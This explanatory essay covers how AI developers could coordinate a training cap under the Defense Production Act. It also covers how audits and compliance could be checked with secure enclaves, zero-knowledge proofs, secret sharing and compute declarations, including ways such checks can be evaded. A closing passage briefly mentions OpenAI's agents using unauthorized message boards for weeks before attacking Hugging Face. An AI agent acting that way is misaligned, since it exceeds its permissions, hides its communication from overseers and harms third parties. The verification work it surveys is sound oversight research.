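Neither of Trump's two authorizations covers AI, but the government has used another part of the Act on AI developers. In October 2023, President Biden relied on the Act when he ordered the Commerce Department to make them report on their most powerful models. The order required reports to the government, not an agreement among competitors, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The maximum fine under the Act's general power to demand information is $10,000, which is a weak penalty for a company of Google's size.

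The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would raise that fine to $100,000. It would also create a subcommittee of officials to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defense. The subcommittee could find a reason to use section 708, but the bill doesn't propose an agreement to limit AI development.

### How a supervised training cap could work

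Suppose the Secretary of Homeland Security sponsored an agreement among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to cap the computation they use for training. The department could hire an evaluator to inspect each company's chips and training logs, much as FEMA's plans let contractors see raw data. The evaluator would report to the department, and the companies would learn only whether the others had complied.

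If Google exceeded the cap, the department could notify Anthropic and OpenAI once the Justice Department and the FTC had approved the notice. The agreement would have to provide for such notices, because the antitrust defense covers only conduct within the agreement's scope. The notice would serve the same purpose as AC-Treuhand's reports on quotas, but the government would permit and supervise it.

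The evaluator would probably benefit too, because Section 708 offers the defense to "any person" who carries out an approved agreement. FEMA's version allowed private organizations with relevant expertise to join, so an evaluator that joined a similar agreement could have much better legal protection than one that relied on private contracts with the developers.

Customers like the plaintiffs in *Buist* would have difficulty winning damages over conduct that the agreement covered. However, the defense would not cover anything the companies agreed to before the government began the process, and the European Commission could still apply Article 101.

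Before approving a cap, the Attorney General would have to consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough, such as a common test with no duty to stop when a rival fails. That finding would be valuable in itself, because the developers have an interest in the answer and it's better for a public official to decide and publish it.

Section 708 may be better suited to an emergency than to a permanent limit on training. After a major attack by AI agents, developers might need to share technical staff, or computing power for safety tests, which Felstead lists among the ways they could cooperate. Sharing scarce resources resembles what companies did in the pandemic much more than capping training does.

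### National defense and the power of the sponsor

A cap might not qualify as national defense. But the Act's definition includes military production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a cap meant to stop AI agents from attacking power grids could plausibly fit. Until 2009, section 708 was for preparedness programs and for expanding production beyond essential civilian needs. Congress then replaced these purposes with "national defense" in general, so an agreement no longer has to increase supply.

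Still, the pandemic agreement and Trump's two authorizations all aimed to increase or secure supplies, while a training cap would restrict supply. An administration that considers faster AI development essential to defense is unlikely to make the required finding. Others would object to stretching the Act further. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for using the Act to intervene in the economy under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense".

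Companies would also depend heavily on the executive branch. The sponsor or the Attorney General can change or end an agreement at any time, and the antitrust defense then no longer covers anything the companies do afterwards. If a new administration ended the training cap, developers would have to stop coordinating immediately or risk antitrust liability.

An agency that buys AI and also holds developers' secrets has a conflict of interest. The Pentagon, which is both the sponsor and the main customer for munitions, would have this conflict if it also sponsored an AI agreement. FEMA's plan reduced this risk by barring contract negotiations in its committees and allowing FEMA to use sensitive data only for the plan.

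Smaller developers might be left out, because the sponsor decides whom to invite. The law requires participants to be "reasonably representative" of the industry or the relevant part of it, but it doesn't entitle any particular company to join. In 2020 AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, had to ask FEMA to include it. The agency answered that it would invite relevant organizations, MedTech Dive reported. Small AI developers could send written comments and attend open meetings, but officials would probably close any meeting about companies' training plans.

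Closing the meetings wouldn't guarantee secrecy. Once officials have participants' records, the public can see them, except for classified information, trade secrets and other legally exempt material. Anyone refused access can complain to a federal court in Washington, D.C., where a judge can examine the records privately and order their release. Court review is a useful check on officials who hide too much, but it gives developers one more reason to keep raw data out of meetings and transcripts.

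Setting up an agreement can also take a long time. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Cadenazzi had been working on a voluntary agreement since about September 2025, but the president did not give the authorization for munitions until the following June. If AI advances as quickly as Amodei fears, nine months could be too long, though officials can move faster in an emergency, as FEMA did when it took 14 weeks.

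Even an approved agreement would remain voluntary. Participants in FEMA's agreement could leave with 15 days' notice, and section 708 contains no fine for breaking a promise to the other companies. Under the same terms, an AI developer close to a breakthrough could give notice and exceed the cap about two weeks later. The other developers would at least know that it had left, because FEMA's agreement required the agency to tell participants.

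## Proving compliance without showing the model or the data

A supervised agreement under the Defense Production Act would still rely on the officials and evaluators who see each company's raw data to keep it secret. Newer tools could let a checker confirm some facts without seeing the evidence. The most developed is the secure enclave, which hides its contents from the computer's operator and can prove what program it ran. An auditor could use one to test a developer's model without seeing the model or showing the developer the test questions.

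### How a test runs inside an enclave

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer wants to protect its model's weights, and the auditor wants to hide its questions because a developer that had them could train the model on the answers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) argues that people have paid particularly little attention to the auditor's side.

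The prototype relies on two features of the hardware. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so the computer's operator can't read it. The chip also has a secret signing key, and its maker vouches for the signature, so outsiders can tell that a signed statement comes from a genuine chip. An audit then goes through these steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
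2. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect. It creates a public key, which locks data, and a private key, which unlocks them and never leaves the enclave.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the public key and a hash of the software. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change at all.) The developer and the auditor compare this hash with the one they expect.
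4. If the hashes match, the developer sends in its encrypted model and the auditor sends in its encrypted test.
5. The enclave unlocks both, runs the test and calculates one overall result.
6. The chip signs a second statement, which ties the result to hashes of the model and the test. The enclave publishes both in a public log and shuts down.

The hardware proves which program ran, but the program determines what leaves the enclave. If the program were written to send the model to the auditor, the chip would still correctly certify that this program ran, and the model would no longer be secret. Both sides therefore have to read the program, or trust someone who has, before they send anything.

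After the audit, the developer can serve customers from another enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the public log. Customers then know that they are using the model that passed the audit.

### Three benchmarks on a small model

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in Amazon's Nitro enclaves. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, XSum (short summaries), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and ToxicChat (toxic replies). They also ran the tests without an enclave, on the same number of ordinary processor cores and on a graphics processor (GPU), the chip normally used to run AI models.

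| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| XSum: similarity to the reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| MMLU: correct answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| ToxicChat: toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference and 2.2 times that of inference on ordinary processors, but the prices in the table suggest that these two figures multiply. Without an enclave, using ordinary processors costs $2.61, already about 21.7 times the $0.12 GPU price. The enclave roughly doubles the cost because it needs a larger rented machine, so the audit costs about 48 times as much as the GPU version.

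A few dollars is still a trivial price for an audit. Speed is more of a problem, because 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave, compared with eight minutes on the GPU.

Because memory was limited, the researchers also compressed the prototype's model to four bits per weight. This version, run in the enclave, scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version on the GPU. In a test for dangerous abilities, a compressed model might stay below a threshold that the full model exceeds. An enclave can compress the model itself and certify which model the smaller version came from, but it can't certify that the two are equally capable.

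Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware vendor. Here that is Amazon, which develops its own AI models, so a rival might hesitate. The parties could repeat the audit on several vendors' hardware and let people choose which result to believe, but then a breach of any one enclave could expose the model and the questions.

### Gemini and questions that no model had seen

Newer enclaves include GPUs, which removes most of the overhead. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, in an enclave with an Nvidia H100 chip. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a private benchmark, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

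The researchers, many of whom work at Google, believe they were the first to protect both a company's frontier-class model and another organization's private benchmark in this way. A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the British government's institute used GPT-2, a very old model, and five sample questions.

Secret code makes such an audit harder than the textbook problem in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires only have to hide two numbers, because both can read the program that compares them. But Google's code for running Gemini contains trade secrets, and an auditor may want to hide its method of scoring the answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code that use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

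They couldn't fully do this in the pilot, because rewriting Gemini's code to use only open functions would have been too much work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit that handled the AILuminate questions, knew it couldn't inspect all the code and went ahead anyway. The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the statement about the enclave's software. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google a good deal. The setup was still better than sending the questions through Gemini's ordinary interface, where Google could have read them.

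AVERI's staff judged Gemini's answers themselves, so the answers left the enclave as well as the score. This matters little for an already public model, but an unreleased model's answers might show what it can do. The evaluator would have to store them more safely than METR stored some of the outputs in its exposed database.

Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5 percent for this kind of enclave. On newer Nvidia B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a speed loss of about 1 to 3 percent when running models and 10 to 13 percent when training them on eight chips. With badly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they tested only speed, not whether the enclave kept its secrets.

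They also used a single machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) judged enclaves better suited to checks on one GPU than to entire training runs, because enclaves didn't yet support multiple GPUs. The B200 results make part of that argument out of date, but a frontier training run uses many machines, and the enclave mode blocks the fastest way to move data between them.

The cost of the hardware is no longer a good reason to refuse an ordinary test. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

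An enclave might persuade developers to allow deeper tests. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits with varying access, data and computing power. Access to a model's inner layers was decisive for detecting whether a developer had manipulated the model's answers, whereas data and computing power mattered more for measuring fairness. An auditor's program could read those layers inside an enclave and report only whether it had found manipulation. Goyal and colleagues also note that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved. OpenAI might have been more willing to allow this if the model had stayed in an enclave.

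### Zero-knowledge proofs

Developers can avoid relying on a chip maker by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. In an audit, the statement might be that a hidden model answers at least 90 percent of a set of questions safely. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
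2. The developer runs the model and turns its calculations into a huge set of equations in whole numbers. For functions that are hard to write as equations, it proves that each result appears in a table prepared in advance.
3. The checker asks for random spot checks on the equations. The developer can answer all of them correctly only if it did the calculation properly, except with a negligible probability.

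The spot checks are efficient because they use a method called sumcheck. Most of a model's computation is adding up products, and sumcheck can check a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds. A sum of about a billion terms (2³⁰) takes 30 rounds.

In each round, the developer sends a simple polynomial and the checker tests it at a random number. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so if the checker picks from 10¹⁹ numbers, a false polynomial has at most a 2 in 10¹⁹ chance of passing that round. In practice, the developer usually derives the random numbers from a hash of its earlier messages, so it can produce the proof without the checker and anyone can verify the proof later.

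*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) shows how to use zero-knowledge proofs for a whole audit. The developer first proves that it trained a model honestly on a hidden dataset, then proves the result of a test a user chose. The method hides the data and the weights but reveals the model's architecture, which rivals might also want.

### What the proofs cost

The computation needed for zero-knowledge proofs of large models has recently fallen sharply. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves which model produced a reply. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 can process about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes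 and takes about 17 seconds to verify. The system uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software.

That would take far too much computation for every customer's question, but an audit is much smaller. A test of 500 questions, each 1,024 tokens long, would total 512,000 tokens. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 could produce the proofs in about 78 minutes, after a one-time preparation of 39 minutes. The checker would need less than two and a half hours. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated proofs of this kind as still requiring research because of the computation they need at frontier scale. That judgment already looks too pessimistic for a short test.

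The cost depends heavily on what the developer wants to prove:

| What the developer proves | Model size (parameters) | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| A reply, with the weights hidden (FlashProve) | 400 billion | 72–94 times ordinary GPU time |
| One step of fine-tuning, with the weights hidden | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes, about 1,000 times the step itself |
| How a finished model performs on 512 tokens chosen by an auditor | 13 billion | About 131 seconds for the parts covered |

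FlashProve has other limits. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens, too few for the long tasks that METR gives to AI agents. FlashProve also reveals the model's architecture, though it hides the weights.

FlashProve covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, but companies normally use a different kind of arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the words the whole-number version preferred, and none matched all the way through. An auditor who relied on such proofs would be testing a close variant of the model that customers use.

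An auditor who wants to keep its test questions secret has another reason to prefer an enclave. To produce a zero-knowledge proof, the developer has to run the model on the questions, which lets the developer see them. These proofs therefore suit tests that can be public or that the auditor will use only once.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's hope that such proofs could help in "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". They could show that a company serves only a model that has passed its tests, but compliance with a limit on training is much harder to prove. Proving a step of fine-tuning takes 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself. If the same ratio held for a whole training run, the proof for a 29-day run would take about 80 years on the same chips.

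*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this problem by proving how well the finished model performs, so the work of producing the proof doesn't grow with the length of the training run. However, the proof doesn't show how much computation the developer used. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that thresholds for training computation still rely on companies' own reports.

### Confidential declarations of computing use

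To check a limit on training computation, someone has to find out what all of a company's chips were doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues proposed a plan for this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025). The plan is mainly for agreements between countries, but companies could use much of it. Each party would declare how it used its chips, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. Checkers would then look for false declarations and undeclared computing.

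The plan has six layers of evidence, each of which is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own:

- **Chip security features** keep a record of what each chip ran, for confidential analysis.
- **Network taps** intercept data that chips send each other, so that checkers can compare the traffic with the declared work.
- **Sensors** measure physical signs such as electricity use, to estimate how much work the chips did.
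- **Whistleblower programs** give staff a safe way to report violations.
- **Interviews** may bring out inconsistencies between employees' accounts.
- **National intelligence agencies** look for violations with their own methods.

The sensors would have to be used with a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have physically secured. Checkers could rerun samples of the declared work there and see whether the results match. They would then compare the total declared work with the sensors' estimate.

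Suppose a company declares 60 units of training and 30 units of work for customers. If the samples match and the sensor readings indicate roughly 90 units, the checkers can report that the declaration is consistent with the evidence, without revealing how the company divided its computing. If the readings indicate 100, the company has to explain the extra 10 units.

The sensors would have to be very accurate, because the plan is supposed to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months. With a 5 percent error, a site with 100,000 chips could have 5,000 chips' worth of work that the checkers can't account for.

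Baker and colleagues thought that until researchers made substantial progress, a company or country could probably get around the technical layers. Whistleblower programs and interviews needed less preparation. Baker and colleagues also warned that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. They suggested that both sides vet the monitoring devices and that several parties approve any enforcement.

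### Adding up 30, 45 and 20 in secret

Companies can calculate a total without enclaves or proofs that take a lot of computation. Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use 30, 45 and 20 units of computing and want to publish only the sum. They can use **secret sharing**, where each company splits its figure into random-looking pieces.

Each company picks two random numbers from 0 to 999. It then chooses a third so that the three add up to its real figure, counting only the last three digits. Anthropic's numbers add up to 2,030, which counts as 30. Each company keeps one number and sends one to each of the others.

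| | Goes to Anthropic | Goes to Google | Goes to OpenAI | Real figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic | 412 | 871 | 747 | 30 |
| From Google | 105 | 368 | 572 | 45 |
| From OpenAI | 650 | 233 | 137 | 20 |
| **Total (last three digits)** | 167 | 472 | 456 | **95** |

Each company adds up the three numbers it now holds and publishes the last three digits of the sum. Google, for example, holds 871, 368 and 233, which add up to 1,472, so it publishes 472. The three published numbers add up to 1,095, and the last three digits give the correct total of 95.

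Google has seen one of Anthropic's numbers, 871, but can't tell whether Anthropic's figure is 30 or 300, because the numbers it hasn't seen could produce either one. No outside auditor has to hold the three real figures, so there is no central file to steal.

The total still reveals some information. Google can subtract its own 45 and learn that the other two use 50 between them, just as meat processors could subtract their own sales from Agri Stats' totals. If Google and OpenAI shared their figures with each other, they could work out Anthropic's exactly.

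The method also can't detect a lie about a company's figure. If Google entered 25 instead of 45, the total would be 75, and the calculation would not reveal the false figure. Each company's own auditor could confirm the figure the company enters. The companies would then get a reliable total, and no auditor would see two rivals' figures.

### What ten questions can reveal

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals whether the statement is true, and an auditor can combine several such answers to narrow down a secret figure. Suppose the auditor knows that a company used between 0 and 1,024 units of computation. It asks for a proof of whether the company used more than 512. If the answer is yes, it asks about 768 next, and if the answer is no, about 256. Each answer halves the range, so after ten questions the auditor knows the figure to within one unit.

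Most of this leak comes from choosing each question after hearing the previous answer. Ten equally spaced thresholds, fixed in advance, would divide the range into only eleven parts, each about 93 units wide. The parties should therefore agree on the thresholds before the audit and limit the number of questions. Usually one question, about the legal limit, should be enough. But asking even that one every month would show roughly when a company crossed the limit.

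An enclave that starts each audit with an empty memory, as in *Attestable Audits*, can't enforce a limit across several audits. The developer can keep count instead, because no test can run without its model. The developer should also watch how detailed the results are, since a test of 500 questions can produce 501 different scores. Showing rivals only a pass or fail is safer.

Some proofs also reveal a little about the weights each time. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves replies from models with about 30 billion parameters, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. A company that used it with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve protects the weights for roughly 16 million requests, and then the company has to repeat the preparation.

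A missing proof can also reveal information about the model. Song (2026) explains in *FlashProve-Next* that an honest company may be unable to prove some replies because the provable version of its model calculates slightly differently. These failures depend on values hidden inside the model, so someone who sees enough failures can learn something about those values. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to make a proof might leak information about the weights. In an audit, the developer could hide the timing by delivering all the proofs on a fixed date.

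### Other models, other data centers and faulty chips

A hash identifies one model. If Google proves that this model passed a test, Google could still have other models, including a more dangerous one that its researchers use internally. Customers can check only the model that answers them, not one that Google never offers them.

A hidden data center would also defeat a limit on training, so Baker and colleagues want checkers to account for every known site and search for others, using satellite images as a supplement. A company could open its accounts and cloud contracts to its auditor to help reveal any hidden sites, but the auditor would then learn commercial secrets that the cryptography had protected.

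Enclaves also depend on hardware that may have flaws, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several known vulnerabilities. A checker can reject a chip with outdated software, but only after someone has discovered the problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that manufacturers have kept the overhead low partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. This weakness is a good reason to hold an important audit at a site that neither the developer nor the auditor controls alone.

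Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this dependence on hardware, as *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) points out. But they rest on mathematical assumptions and on software that may contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used a proof-checking program to verify FlashProve's protocol, but the verification doesn't cover the fast software people would use every day.

### What people still have to inspect

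An enclave can prove that a model scored 40 percent on a hacking test, but not that a model with this score is safe to release. Someone still has to decide whether the test measures the danger. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that verifying a company's compliance with a limit on computation doesn't show that the limit addresses the risk.

People also have to review the software and keep a list of approved versions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a conflict of interest when the organization that runs an AI system also keeps this list, and favors an independent custodian. For AI safety audits, a regulator or standards body could be that custodian. Unlike a shared auditor, it would need to know only which software to accept, so it would hold none of the developers' secrets.

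Inspectors would have to visit data centers to confirm that the chips and sensors are where the company says they are. They would also have to talk to staff, since a proof about a model can't show why OpenAI's agents could use unauthorized message boards for weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Inspectors will learn things that rivals would like to know, so they will still need controls like METR's.
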